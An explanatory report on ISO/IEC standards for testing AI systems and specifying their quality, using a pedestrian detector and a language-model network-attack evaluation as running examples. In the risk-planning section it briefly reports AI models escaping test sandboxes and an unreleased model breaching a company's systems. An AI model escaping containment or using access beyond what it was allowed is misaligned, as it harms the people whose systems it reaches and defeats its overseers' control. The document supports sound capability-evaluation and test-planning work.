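# ISO/IEC standards for testing and evaluating the quality of AI systems

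## The standards, who writes them and what they cover

ISO (the International Organization for Standardization) and IEC (the International Electrotechnical Commission) publish voluntary technical standards for most industries. Since 2020 they have also published documents on how to test artificial intelligence (AI) and describe its quality. ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 introduces software testers to AI. The ISO/IEC 42119 series adapts an older family of software-testing standards to AI systems. ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of characteristics for specifying and measuring a product's quality.

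Much of this collection is unfinished. Only one of the four parts of the 42119 series on ISO's project list of 22 June 2026 had been published. Anyone citing these documents therefore needs to know each one's type and stage of development, because a published requirement on test records and an early draft on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or do harm) can appear in the same series under almost the same number.

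### The committees

ISO and IEC rely on their members, rather than their own staff, to write standards. The members are national bodies, such as ANSI in the United States, BSI in the United Kingdom and DIN in Germany, which send experts to technical committees and vote on what the committees produce. Computing concerns both organisations, so they run a joint committee for it, JTC 1. According to its *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2025), a draft for its November 2025 plenary, JTC 1 develops the information technology standards that apply across domains. It divides the work among subcommittees, whose subjects on ISO's list include character sets and programming languages.

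The subcommittee for software and systems engineering, SC 7, is responsible for the 29119 series on software testing. SC 42, the subcommittee for AI, is much younger. ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024) traces it to a resolution at a plenary in Vladivostok. The management boards of ISO and IEC considered the proposal in November 2017, and SC 42 first met in April 2018. ANSI runs its secretariat, and Wael Diab will chair it until the end of 2027, according to ISO. SC 42 is also responsible for guiding other ISO and IEC committees that develop AI applications. Smart Cities World's *Singapore puts forward standard for testing GenAI systems* reported that more than 35 national bodies and over 250 experts were expected at SC 42's first plenary in the ASEAN region.

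SC 42 and SC 7 share Joint Working Group 2 (JWG 2), which writes the 42119 series on AI testing. A proposal for the two subcommittees to work together on the subject was before SC 42's plenary in spring 2021. In November 2024 the group's convenors were Adam Smith for SC 42 and Stuart Reid for SC 7, both from BSI. Smith had also been project editor of 25059, the quality model, so it shares at least one author with the testing documents.

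SC 42 and SC 7 have disagreed despite sharing a working group. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) show that in April 2024 SC 42 objected to an SC 7 proposal for a new standard on testing machine-learning systems, numbered 29119-16. SC 42 said the proposal overlapped heavily with a "TS 29119-11" already in development, and preferred that SC 7 contribute any missing material to that project. ISO/IEC very probably published that project in 2025 as TS 42119-2, since the subject matches, both subcommittees wrote it, and a sales catalogue links the 2025 document to the 2020 report. Part 3 certainly changed its number, since the same resolutions list it as TS 17847. Readers who find either old number in an article from those years can look for the 42119 series.

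### What each type of document may require

Under ISO and IEC drafting rules, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. Anyone who claims conformity with a standard must meet its stated requirements. A document's type limits which of these kinds of provision it may contain.

International Standards and Technical Specifications may both contain requirements, but an International Standard needs the broadest agreement among national bodies. ISO and IEC use a Technical Specification when a subject is still developing, or when they expect agreement on an International Standard later. A Technical Report only informs, so nobody can conform or fail to conform to it. *Guidelines on the testing of AI-based systems* (ISO/IEC, 2020), published as TR 29119-11, is a Technical Report. It explains that a Technical Report contains a different kind of data from the other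 two types, such as data on the state of the art.

The free preview of TS 42119-2, *Overview of testing AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), contains three requirements worded with "shall". Testers must follow the test processes in 29119-2, document their work in accordance with 29119-3, and determine a suitable treatment for each risk that testing can address. Identifying the stakeholders is only recommended, with "should". Because two of the three requirements refer to other standards, someone who buys the 34-page document for 159 Swiss francs needs at least two more to find out what conformity involves.

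A document's type limits what it can contain, so a Technical Specification can include requirements but does not have to. Parts 3 and 7 of the ISO/IEC 42119 series will be Technical Specifications, but their published scopes include guidance but no mention of requirements. The scope of Part 8 does include requirements.

The standards are voluntary, so even a "shall" is not binding unless a contract or a law refers to it. The cover of the final draft, ISO/IEC DTS 42119-2, carries a standing notice that reviewers may have to consider the possibility of national regulations one day referring to the text.

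### From new project to publication

ISO tracks each project with a two-part code that gives the stage and then the step within it. A committee can register a preliminary work item to explore a subject before it asks the national bodies to vote on a new project. In April 2024 ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 set eight weeks for one such ballot and twelve for several others.

An approved project enters the work programme at stage 20.00, and a working group drafts the text. At stage 30, the national bodies comment on a committee draft. At stage 40, the enquiry, they vote on a Draft International Standard (DIS), and stage 50 is the vote on the final text. Code 60.00 means the document is in production, and 60.60 means it has been published. Reviews follow at intervals. Code 90.60 marks the close of a review, 90.92 a decision to revise, and 95.99 withdrawal. A Technical Specification normally skips the enquiry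 and goes from the committee draft to a final draft, labelled DTS.

The last steps before publication can go quickly. National bodies voted on the final draft of TS 42119-2 from 9 June to 4 August 2025. According to ISO/IEC's record, the document entered production on 5 August, and it was published on 3 November.

Part 3 has been delayed. It covers verification and validation (V&V) analysis, the standards' term for formal methods, simulation and evaluation, which complement testing. SC 42 agreed to launch the new-project ballot in April 2022, and DIN's *ISO/IEC DTS 42119-3* dates the start of the project to November of that year. In 2024 SC 42 extended the timetable to 36 months and set 30 July 2025 as the publication date, but Part 3 was not published by then. The catalogue entry for the first final draft from ISO/IEC (2025) shows code 50.92, with dates in October 2025, which means that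 the draft went back to the committee. ISO/IEC (2026) then issued a second final draft, DTS 42119-3.2. ISO's June list has it at 50.00, the start of the approval stage, and ANSI's web shop had it on sale in August, when DIN still listed Part 3 as a draft. There is no sign of a published edition, so any statement about its content is based on draft text.

### Where each document stands

Most of the stage codes below come from ISO's June 2026 list for SC 42. Drafts can move to a new stage within weeks, so anyone relying on a draft should check its code again.

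| Document | Type | Scope | Committee | Date | Latest known status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119-1 to -4 | International Standards | Software testing: concepts, processes, documentation, test design techniques | SC 7, with IEEE | 2021–2022 | Published |
| TR 29119-11 | Technical Report | Guidelines on testing AI-based systems | SC 7 | November 2020 | Published; review closed March 2026, no outcome recorded |
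| TS 42119-2 | Technical Specification | Applying the 29119 series to AI systems, according to risk | SC 42 and SC 7 | November 2025 | Published |
| TS 42119-3 | Technical Specification | V&V analysis of AI systems | JWG 2 | Second final draft, 2026 | In approval (50.00) |
| TS 42119-7 | Technical Specification | Red teaming | JWG 2 | Registered April 2025 | New project (20.00) |
| TS 42119-8 | Technical Specification | Quality assessment of generative text systems | SC 42 | No date set | New project (20.00) |
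| 25059, first edition | International Standard | Quality model for AI systems | SC 42 | June 2023 | Published, due for revision (90.92) |
| 25059, second edition | International Standard | Quality models for AI systems | SC 42 | Draft of 2025 | Enquiry vote closed (40.60) |
| TS 25058 | Technical Specification | Guidance for evaluating AI quality | SC 42 | 2024 | Published, due for revision (90.92) |
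| TR 24029-1 | Technical Report | Robustness of neural networks: overview | SC 42 | 2021 | Published |
| 24029-2 | International Standard | Robustness of neural networks: formal methods | SC 42 | 2023 | Published |
| 24029-3 | International Standard | Robustness of neural networks: statistical methods | SC 42 | Draft | Enquiry vote closed (40.60) |
| 23282 | International Standard | Evaluation methods for natural language processing | SC 42 | Committee draft | Comment period closed (30.60) |

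The whole family builds on the 29119 series, which ISO and IEC publish jointly with IEEE, a professional body for engineers. Some testers have organised opposition to the series. The four parts in the table describe how to organise, document and design tests for any software, and TS 42119-2 supplements them by describing what changes for AI.

ISO/IEC TR 29119-11 is free, unlike most documents in its family, and testers still find it the plainest account of why AI is hard to test. Its review closed on 5 March 2026. A decision would normally change its stage code to 90.92 for revision, 90.93 for confirmation or 90.99 for withdrawal. ISO/IEC's catalogue page shows only that the review closed, and BSI's entry read "Current, Under Review" in August 2026. Neither entry records a decision. Revision or withdrawal would not be surprising, because TS 42119-2 now covers much of the same material and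 can impose requirements.

The quality documents are also changing. ISO/IEC (2023) published the first edition of 25059 in June of that year, and the edition in preparation, ISO/IEC DIS 25059, will replace it. The enquiry on the European version closed on 12 March 2026. CEN, the European standards committee that adopts many ISO texts, lists July 2027 as the publication date in its catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 25059*. arc42's *ISO/IEC 25059*, a page from a software-architecture project, labels the ISO draft a final draft. ISO's June list does not support that label, though the draft may have advanced since. Until the new edition appears, 25059 means the 2023 text. Evaluators use the companion document, TS 25058, to assess a system against the characteristics in 25059. Its successor, ISO/IEC AWI 25058, will add a set of quality measures. The new designation omits "TS", so SC 42 apparently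 intends to make the document a full International Standard.

The documents most relevant to testing language models are also the least finished. The red-teaming specification, Part 7 of ISO/IEC 42119, entered the work programme on 15 April 2025, and DIN's *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7* still listed it as a new project in August 2026. Singapore proposed Part 8 (ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-8), which covers benchmarks and red teaming for generative systems. A working group has a draft of Part 8, but according to its scope it builds on Part 7 and ISO/IEC 23282, neither of which is final. In 2024 SC 42 planned to publish 23282 by October 2025, but by June 2026 it had not yet reached the enquiry vote.

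### The basic terms, with a pedestrian detector

A pedestrian detector is a program that marks the people in an image from a car's camera. It is an easy case for the standards because its job is fixed and a person looking at the same image can usually tell whether the output is correct.

In the 29119 series, a test case combines preconditions, inputs and an expected result. A test case for the detector might have a particular software version and the camera's night setting as preconditions, a photograph of a street at dusk as the input, and two boxes around two people as the expected result. To compare the actual output with the expected result, the tester needs a test oracle, which ISO/IEC define in the 2020 report as the "source of information for determining whether a test has passed or failed". The oracle is often a specification, but it can also be a similar program or a human expert.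 For the detector, it is usually a set of labels that people have drawn on the images.

ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 calls the labelled value the "ground truth" and notes that this value need not match the real world. For example, if the annotator overlooked a man behind a parked van, a detector that finds him fails the test. The 2020 report treats the difficulty of knowing the right answer, called the "test oracle problem", as the main challenge in testing AI.

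Verification confirms, with objective evidence, that a system meets its specified requirements, while validation confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. Suppose the specification for a car's pedestrian detector requires it to find 99% of standing adults within 40 metres in daylight (the figures are invented). An engineer verifies the detector by running it on labelled daylight images and counting how many of these adults it finds. To validate it, the engineer checks whether it is suitable for a car that will drive through a real city, where people also use wheelchairs and walk in the rain. A detector can pass verification but fail validation if the specification left out wheelchair users.

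Two terms cause confusion when software testers work with machine-learning engineers. In TS 42119-2, as in machine learning generally, "validation data" means data for comparing candidate models during development, and using it does not validate anything in the sense above. The specification uses "test data" for the data that assesses the finished model, which must not overlap with the training or validation data. "False positive" causes more confusion, because in the 2020 report it means a test that someone wrongly reports as a pass, whereas an engineer who works on the detector will take it to mean that the detector reported a pedestrian who was not there. A test report that uses "false positive" needs to define it.

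The detector is narrow AI, which the 2020 report defines as AI "focused on a single well-defined task to address a specific problem". It defines general AI as AI with intelligent behaviour comparable to a human's across the full range of cognitive abilities. A large language model that writes letters, translates and repairs code does not fit the definition of narrow AI, and it can be tested without first settling whether it matches a human in every respect. It is better described as a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, including tasks its developer did not plan for.

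Those unplanned tasks make testing harder. A dangerous capability is a model's ability to do something that could cause severe harm if someone misused it or if the model acted on it unasked. For example, a model may learn to find software flaws from ordinary training on code, and that skill is useful to both security teams and attackers. TS 42119-2 defines 46 terms, but not "capability" or "dangerous capability". It defines risk as the combination of a negative event's probability and severity, so a harmful ability could count as one source of risk.

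### The running task

An evaluator must report whether a general-purpose language model can carry out a multi-step attack on a simulated company network. The model has to break into one machine, obtain passwords or other credentials there, use them to reach other machines, and copy a protected file from a server. It works through a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions during the test. Nobody wrote a specification requiring this ability, so the evaluator cannot verify the model against its requirements as with the detector. The model can also take many routes and fail at many points. If it reaches the file, the evaluator has to establish that it did so by attacking the network and not through a flaw in the simulation. If it stops halfway, the evaluator has to judge whether it lacks the ability or would have succeeded with better tools, clearer instructions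 or more attempts.

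## Writing quality requirements for an AI system

A tester cannot call a result good or bad until someone has decided what result is acceptable. The maker of a pedestrian detector has usually done this in a specification. Nobody has done it for the network attack, so the evaluator must choose both what to measure and what level would be too high. ISO and IEC set out a general method for such decisions, SQuaRE (Systems and software Quality Requirements and Evaluation), in the ISO/IEC 25000 family of standards. SC 42 extends the method to AI in ISO/IEC 25059.

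### From a characteristic to a number

Quality is too broad to measure directly, so a quality model divides it into characteristics, such as reliability, and divides most of those into sub-characteristics, such as availability. ISO/IEC 25010 contains the general model for software products. It only names and defines these qualities, so the tester next looks for something to count or time, such as crashes in a month. In SQuaRE, each such measurement is a quality measure element. A formula combines two or more of these elements into a quality measure, the number used in a requirement.

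ISO/IEC 25023 is a catalogue of these formulas. In a draft revision of January 2026, *Measurement of product quality*, ISO (2026) gives many of them the same form:

X = 1 − A/B

"Functional accuracy" is calculated as X = 1 − A/B, where A is the number of test cases that miss a specified threshold and B is the total number of test cases for that function. If an object-recognition function misclassifies 10 of 100 images, X is 0.9. "Functional correctness" uses the same formula but counts whole functions instead of test cases. A product with one faulty function out of 20 scores 0.95, however badly that function fails.

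The measure becomes a requirement when someone gives it a target value, such as "X must be at least 0.95". ISO leaves the target to the developer, or to agreement between buyer and supplier, because the right value depends on the type of software and its users' needs. The draft's nearest thing to a general benchmark is a note that accuracy above 0.9 is usually high, depending on context. That may be too low for a pedestrian detector, which could miss one person in ten at 0.9.

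During the evaluation, the tester compares the measured value with the target, following a process in ISO/IEC 25040. ISO warns that the measured value also depends on the quality and extent of the testing. Two laboratories can therefore report different values for the same product even if neither made a mistake.

### The quality model for AI

SC 42 kept the list of characteristics in 25010 and added to it. The first edition of 25059 extends the 2011 edition of 25010. The draft second edition in CEN's catalogue extends the 2023 edition, in which ISO (2023) added safety as a characteristic, so the draft has nine characteristics instead of the first edition's eight. Usability is now called "interaction capability", and portability is now called "flexibility".

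The table shows the sub-characteristics that SC 42 added for AI, under the draft's names for the characteristics. All but the last are also in the first edition.

| Added item | Characteristic | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Functional adaptability | Functional suitability | How accurately the system can learn from data or from the results of earlier actions, and use this in later predictions |
| User controllability | Interaction capability | How well a user can intervene appropriately and in time |
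| Transparency | Interaction capability | How well relevant stakeholders receive appropriate information about the system |
| Robustness | Reliability | How well the system keeps its level of functional correctness under any circumstances |
| Intervenability | Security | How well an operator can intervene in time to prevent harm or hazard |
| Environmental sustainability | Performance efficiency | A state in which the ecosystem and its functions last for present and future generations |

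SC 42 also changed the entry for functional correctness, which still means that a product gives correct results with the needed precision. ISO/IEC attach a note that AI systems, particularly those that use machine learning, "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances", because some error rate is normal. No detector is likely to meet a requirement to find every pedestrian, so the requirement has to state an error rate and someone has to justify it. ISO/IEC also warn of trade-offs. For example, making a model more robust can make it slower or less accurate on ordinary inputs.

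Some of the added items are harder to quantify than they look. Robustness covers "any circumstances", which no test can do, so the requirement has to name the circumstances. More functional adaptability is not always better because, as ISO/IEC explain, a system that learns from its own earlier decisions can reinforce a poor one. Environmental sustainability is oddly defined as the condition of an ecosystem, which is not something a product can have more or less of. The draft also still needs editing, since its definition of "control" includes a note about social sustainability that belongs elsewhere.

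User controllability and intervenability overlap, but intervenability is specifically for preventing harm. In the 2022 draft of the first edition, ISO/IEC described the key to intervenability as being able to observe the system's state and move it from an unsafe state to a safe one. For example, a driver who can turn down the detector's warning sound has some user controllability, while an engineer who can make the car slow down when the detector malfunctions has intervenability.

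### Quality in use and service quality

The product quality model describes the system itself, and the quality-in-use model describes what happens when people use the system in a particular setting. For example, a detector can be fast and accurate but give so many warnings that drivers switch it off.

The first edition has five characteristics for quality in use: effectiveness, efficiency, satisfaction, freedom from risk and context coverage. SC 42 added transparency under satisfaction, and societal and ethical risk mitigation under freedom from risk. The first edition defines societal and ethical risk mitigation as the degree to which an AI system mitigates potential risk to society, while the draft's definition covers "societal or ethical risks". A note in both editions lists what the term includes, such as fairness, privacy, human control of technology and respect for the rule of law.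 Crime and misuse are not on the list, although the rule of law could be read to cover a network attack.

The draft also introduces a model for AI services, because users and organisations need good support for their AI systems. The model adds traceability (whether service outcomes can be linked to user needs), service adaptability and customizability. These matter to a company that buys AI as a service but add little to either case here.

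### What TS 25058 adds to the evaluation

ISO (2024) published TS 25058, *Guidance for quality evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) systems*, to help developers evaluate their systems one sub-characteristic at a time. It gives no exact measurements or thresholds, because these vary from system to system. For availability, fault tolerance and many other sub-characteristics, it only refers the reader to the 2016 edition of ISO/IEC 25023 in a single sentence, but it gives more guidance where AI differs from ordinary software.

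For functional correctness, the developer first chooses measures that suit the type of problem and the stakeholders' aims, including a way to assess the system's unpredictability. The developer then compares candidate models on validation data and tests the chosen one again on new data before deployment. Both datasets should represent real operating conditions. ISO also recommends checking results for known groups to find bias, and continuing to measure correctness after release. It suggests test methods including expert panels for systems that replace expert judgement, and simulation for systems that act physically on their surroundings.

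To evaluate user controllability, the tester needs a running system, test items for each control and a toolkit that can issue instructions and record the response. The tests check whether each control works, how long it takes, how many operations it needs and whether it still works when the tester introduces faults. For functional adaptability, ISO recommends a feedback loop that monitors the system, analyses whether it needs to change, plans the change and carries it out. For robustness, the developer should define the system's normal operating conditions and then look for the points at which it breaks.

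All these steps are recommendations, so a developer who skips the final test on new data has not broken a requirement.

### A requirement for the pedestrian detector

The figures in this example are illustrative. A carmaker needs the detector to find adults early enough for the car to brake. The relevant characteristic is functional suitability, the sub-characteristic is functional correctness, and functional accuracy is a suitable measure.

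The carmaker still has to define a test case. Here, each test case is one labelled adult, standing or in a wheelchair, within 40 metres of the car in daylight. The detector passes if its box covers at least half of the person's labelled area. A is then the number of adults it misses, and B is the number of labelled adults. The requirement could read:

> Functional accuracy shall be at least 0.99 for adults within 40 metres in daylight, measured on at least 5,000 labelled adults whose images the developer did not use for training or model selection.

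Suppose the detector misses 40 of 5,000 adults. X is 1 − 40/5,000 = 0.992, which meets the target. If 200 of those adults use wheelchairs and the detector misses 14 of them, its accuracy is 0.93 for wheelchair users and about 0.995 for everyone else. Wheelchair users are too small a group to change the overall figure much, so the carmaker should set a separate target for each group that matters.

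The measured accuracy is also subject to sampling error, which the formula does not account for. If the 5,000 cases are independent, a result of 0.992 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.989 to 0.994, so the detector's true accuracy could be slightly below the 0.99 target. The requirement therefore has to state whether the target applies to the measured value or to the lower end of the interval.

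The measure also counts only missed people. A detector that drew one box over the whole street would score 1.0, but the car would brake all the time. The carmaker needs a second requirement to limit how often the detector reports people who are not there, perhaps to once in ten hours of driving. A detector reports a person when its confidence exceeds a cut-off. Lowering the cut-off finds more real people but also produces more false alarms, so meeting one requirement makes the other harder to meet. ISO recommends that developers set such cut-offs with the business users, since the choice depends on which error is worse.

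### A requirement for the network attack

The same method almost works for the language model. Each test case is one run in which the model tries to break into the simulated network and copy the protected file, and the measure is the share of runs in which it succeeds by attacking the network. The 25023 catalogue is not meant to be exhaustive, and ISO allows users to define their own measures if they explain how these relate to the quality model.

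The first difficulty is the direction of the scale. Most measures in 25023 treat values closer to 1 as better. That would suit a security firm that wants a model to test its clients' networks, but this evaluator wants a limit on success. ISO allows for measures that run the other way, as long as a note explains how to read them. A requirement could therefore read:

> The model shall copy the protected file in no more than 2% of runs when its safeguards are disabled and it has the tools and instructions listed in the test plan.

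The 2% and the detector's 99% are both invented, but the 2% is much harder to replace with a justified number. A carmaker can compare its detector with human drivers and study what happens when the car brakes late. A limit on attack success per run is harder to justify because an attacker can run the model again. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success and the attempts are independent, 50 attempts have about a 64% chance of at least one success. A limit on success within a fixed number of attempts or a fixed budget would probably be more useful. Some developers publish capability thresholds that could help to set such a limit.

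Weak testing also makes this requirement easier to meet. If the harness drops connections or the instructions confuse the model, fewer runs succeed and the model appears safer. In contrast, a similar fault in the detector's test would lower its score, which gives the developer a reason to look for the cause. Too few runs can also make the model appear safer than it is. Even if none of 20 independent runs succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as about 14% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). The requirement should therefore specify the number of runs and how much effort to put into getting the best performance from the model.

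The words "with its safeguards disabled" make this a requirement on what the model is able to do. A company that offers the model with refusal training and filters also needs a requirement on that finished product, which could pass even if the underlying model fails.

### Can a quality model describe a hazard?

A requirement on dangerous capabilities has no obvious place in ISO/IEC 25059. arc42's page on the standard defines functional suitability as the degree to which a product provides functions that meet stated and implied needs. A dangerous capability is an unwanted function that works well, and ordinary training on code can improve it, so a new version of a model could score higher on functional suitability and also be more dangerous. Robustness and functional adaptability raise the same problem, because a robust model keeps working when the network behaves unexpectedly and a functionally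 adaptable one can use a failed login to choose its next move.

One measure in the draft of ISO/IEC 25023 works against this. ISO calculates functional appropriateness as the share of a product's functions that trace to a specified requirement. Since nobody required the ability to attack networks, counting it as a function lowers the score. However, a harmless unplanned ability, such as writing limericks, lowers the score by the same amount. The evaluator also has to list the functions first, which nobody can do completely for a general-purpose model, and ISO allows the list to include only the functions needed for a particular use.

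The draft offers a better answer. ISO ties functional suitability to the needs of intended users, but product quality as a whole to the needs of a product's "various stakeholders". A company whose network is at risk is arguably one of those stakeholders, with an implied need not to be attacked. The objection is right about functional suitability but not about the whole model, because other parts of it can express limits on harm.

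Safety is the most direct of these. The web page *ISO 25010* describes it as the degree to which a product avoids a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. Two of its sub-characteristics could support requirements for the model. Operational constraint could support a requirement that it use only machines it has permission to use, and risk identification a requirement that it recognise when a series of requested steps amounts to an attack. "Fail safe" helps less, because it concerns what a product does after a failure, and a model that breaks into a server on request may not have failed. It is also unclear whether a stolen file counts as endangered property. The definition on arc42's page includes harm to business and software, so it would cover the theft more easily.

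An evaluator who cites the first edition of 25059 cannot use any of this, because its model has no safety characteristic. Until the second edition appears, the evaluator can cite the 2023 edition of 25010 alongside the first edition of 25059. The contents list of the draft 25023 includes measures for safety, but ISO leaves their target values to the user, as is its general policy.

Both editions include intervenability. It could support a requirement that an operator be able to stop an attack within five seconds (again, an invented figure), and the tests for control functions in TS 25058 would suit this requirement well. But the requirement only helps if the operator wants to stop the attack. It offers some protection when a model acts unasked, but not when a criminal runs a copy of the model on their own computers, because the criminal is then the operator.

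Societal and ethical risk mitigation covers harm to outsiders, so a limit on misuse fits naturally under it. However, its definition in terms of a "degree" of mitigation can mislead. Suppose safeguards reduce the success rate of misuse from 40% to 1% for one model and from 80% to 2% for another. Both sets of safeguards prevent 97.5% of the successes, but misuse still succeeds twice as often with the second model. A requirement should therefore limit the remaining risk, not only specify the proportion that safeguards must remove.

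Both editions also have an Annex B, "How a risk-based approach relates to a quality-based approach and quality models". In the 2022 draft of the first edition, it has a general section, a section on the relationship with standards and a comparison of the two approaches. Judging by these headings, the annex supports an evaluator in using a risk assessment to decide which quality requirements to write. The annex is informative, so it cannot impose a limit itself.

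| Part of the model | What it can express about the network attack | What the user has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (draft second edition) | The model stays within the machines it may use | What counts as a hazard, and how many violations are acceptable |
| Intervenability | An operator can stop an attack in progress | Who the operator is, the longest acceptable delay and how often the control must work |
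| Societal and ethical risk mitigation | Few attacks succeed despite the safeguards | Which harms count, and the highest acceptable success rate |
| Annex B | A link between the risk assessment and the requirements (judging by its headings) | The risk assessment and the level of acceptable risk |

An evaluator does not have to use these parts. Under the draft 25023, whoever writes the requirements selects the characteristics, so an evaluation of a language model could conform without considering safety. One stated purpose of 25059 is to help people check whether a set of requirements is complete. An evaluator who uses it this way will notice if no requirement covers its entries on harm. But none of those entries mentions attacks on computer networks, so someone still has to identify that hazard before a requirement can be written for it.

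## Turning risks into a test plan

Under the 29119 series, a test plan starts with a list of risks, such as a network attack. Few teams can test everything, so they decide which risks matter most and focus their testing on those. ISO calls this risk-based testing, and TS 42119-2 applies it to AI.

### The planning steps

In ISO's *Software and systems engineering — Software testing — Part 2* (2021), the standard numbered 29119-2, testing has three layers. The organisation sets a general policy, test managers plan and monitor each project, and testers design and run the tests and report anything unexpected. The test plan belongs to the managers' layer. Its test strategy describes how the team will test, and the work of producing one comes down to five steps:

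1. Identify the risks.
2. Rate each risk by its likelihood and consequences, and combine the two into a level of exposure.
3. Choose test levels and test types for the risks that testing can treat. A level is a stage, such as testing one component or the complete system. A type concentrates on one quality, such as speed.
4. Assign test design techniques, which are procedures for deriving test cases.
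5. Set completion criteria, the conditions under which testing counts as complete (a target for test coverage, for example).

Suppose a carmaker worries that its pedestrian detector will miss people at dusk. Such misses would have severe consequences, and they are fairly likely because few of the training images show dusk. The carmaker decides to check the images first and then test the model in isolation before installing it in a car. It uses equivalence partitioning, which divides inputs into groups whose members the system should treat alike and draws tests from each group. The carmaker chooses daylight, dusk and night as its groups. Testing is complete when the detector has processed 1,000 labelled adults from each group (an invented figure).

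Testing cannot treat every risk. ISO's example is a shortage of trained program designers. TS 42119-2 also allows a team to accept a risk, transfer it or prepare a contingency plan. Treating one risk can also create another. In the network attack, for example, a model that is good at breaking into machines might break out of the simulation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that models from OpenAI and other laboratories had escaped sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them, during testing. It also reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluator should therefore list the risk that the test itself harms someone.

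### Test levels and types for data and models

Software testers usually work from small items to large ones, through unit, integration, system and acceptance testing. The contents list of the earlier technical report, TR 29119-11, includes these levels but puts training data, test data and model updates in a separate chapter on machine learning (ISO, 2020). TS 42119-2 adds two levels, data quality testing and model testing, which normally come between unit and integration testing. A system with several models needs both for each model.

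Data quality testing is meant to reduce the risk that poor data produces a poor model. One type is data representativeness testing. For the detector, this means checking whether the images include enough wheelchair users, rain and dusk. The catalogue summary of TS 42119-2 also mentions dataset validation, checks on the ground truth (the labels) and feature validation. A feature is a measurable property that the model uses as input, such as an object's distance from the car.

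In model testing, the tester checks that the model performs acceptably in its intended context of use. The summary mentions performance, robustness and concept drift. ISO defines concept drift as a change in the statistical properties of the input data that makes the model perform worse. For example, concept drift may affect a detector trained before electric scooters became common. ISO calls it essential to repeat the initial model tests periodically after release.

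These test types fit the language model less well. Good training data doesn't prevent a dangerous capability, since accurate and varied examples of attack code would probably make the model better at attacks. An outside evaluator may also lack access to the training data. Repeating the model tests is still useful even without drift, because better tools can make an unchanged model more dangerous, so a result may be out of date within months.

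### Rating rare and severe risks

TS 42119-2 has the tester combine likelihood and consequence, but its section on risk-based testing contains no formula. A common method is to score each from 1 to 5 and multiply. Suppose a team rates two risks of a general-purpose model this way. A wrong summary is likely (4) but does little damage (2), so it scores 8. Misuse of the model to shut down a hospital network seems very unlikely (1) but would be catastrophic (5), so it scores 5. The team therefore tests summaries first. A risk with a likelihood of 1 can score at most 5, so if the team only has time for risks that score 6 or more, it will never test such a risk, however bad the outcome.

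However, these scores are ordinal, so only their order has meaning. A likelihood of 4 is higher than a likelihood of 2, but not necessarily twice as high. A sensible ranking should not depend on which numbers label the levels, but this one does. If the team labelled the five severity levels 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, which would be just as valid, the wrong summary would still score 8, but the hospital attack would score 16 and move to the top.

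The levels are more useful with quantities attached. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* gives an example of a likelihood band that spans a factor of ten. Suppose that each step on both scales means ten times more, that a wrong summary costs $10,000 and happens ten times a year, and that the hospital attack costs $10 million and happens once in 100 years. Both risks then cost an average of $100,000 a year, yet multiplying the levels gives the summaries a score of 8 and the attack a score of 5. The team should add the levels instead, which gives 6 for both, because each step up a scale multiplies the underlying quantity by ten. Adding still fails at the top severity level, which has no upper limit. If the attack cost $1 billion, its average annual cost would be 100 times that of the summaries, but its severity score would still be 5.

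A risk matrix is a table that turns frequency and severity ratings into priorities. Cox (2008) found in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. When frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, a matrix can lead to decisions that are worse than random. The risks of a general-purpose model probably follow this pattern.

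Giving severity more weight everywhere does not reliably solve the problem. In an example from *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021), one fault spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills 10 pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, the small spill is a medium risk and the large one is a high risk. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the large one.

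A narrower fix is to put every plausible risk with a severity of 5 into the test plan, whatever its likelihood, and rank only the remaining risks by exposure. This rule is compatible with TS 42119-2, but evaluators have to add it themselves. The likelihood of a harmful attack depends partly on whether the model can carry one out, which is what the test is supposed to establish. Without the rule, a team could assume that the model can't, rate the risk as unlikely, and skip the test that would have checked the assumption. ISO suggests estimating likelihood from factors such as staff capabilities, system complexity and historical information, which are better suited to predicting software defects than a criminal's decisions.

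The rule needs a definition of "severe" that the team fixes before it rates any risks, or people will move risks in and out of the top level to suit the budget. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The theft of one file falls far short of that. However, if a model can break into one company's network, copies of it can attack many companies at once, so the evaluator should rate the damage someone could do with the ability, not the damage from a single run.

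### Where the list of risks comes from

A severity rule only works for risks that someone has already listed. TS 42119-2 offers several starting points for identifying them, including the system's functions and checklists based on quality models such as 25010 and 25059. ISO divides an AI system into six areas for the analysis: development and operational processes, AI functions, the model, data, inputs, and outputs.

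This works well for the detector. Mislabelled images belong under data, dirt on the lens under inputs, and a warning that reaches the brakes too late under outputs. For a language model, a tester using the same areas would probably think of biased training data, wrong answers and malicious instructions hidden in a web page. A network attack could go under outputs, but the tester would have to think of it unprompted, because all six areas describe the system and its development rather than people who want to misuse it.

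Annex C of TS 42119-2 also has an example risk assessment. The main text refers to it for the treatment of two risks, incorrect results and bias. In both, the model does its intended job badly. The annex may cover other risks, but it is only informative. The requirement to determine suitable treatments applies to "identified risks", so a team that never thinks of network attacks can meet the requirement without testing for them.

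TS 42119-2 refers to ISO/IEC 23894 for the process of finding risks. ISO/IEC 23894 helps organisations build risk management into their AI work and can be adapted to any organisation, according to the OECD's catalogue entry *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Guidance on risk management* (2026).

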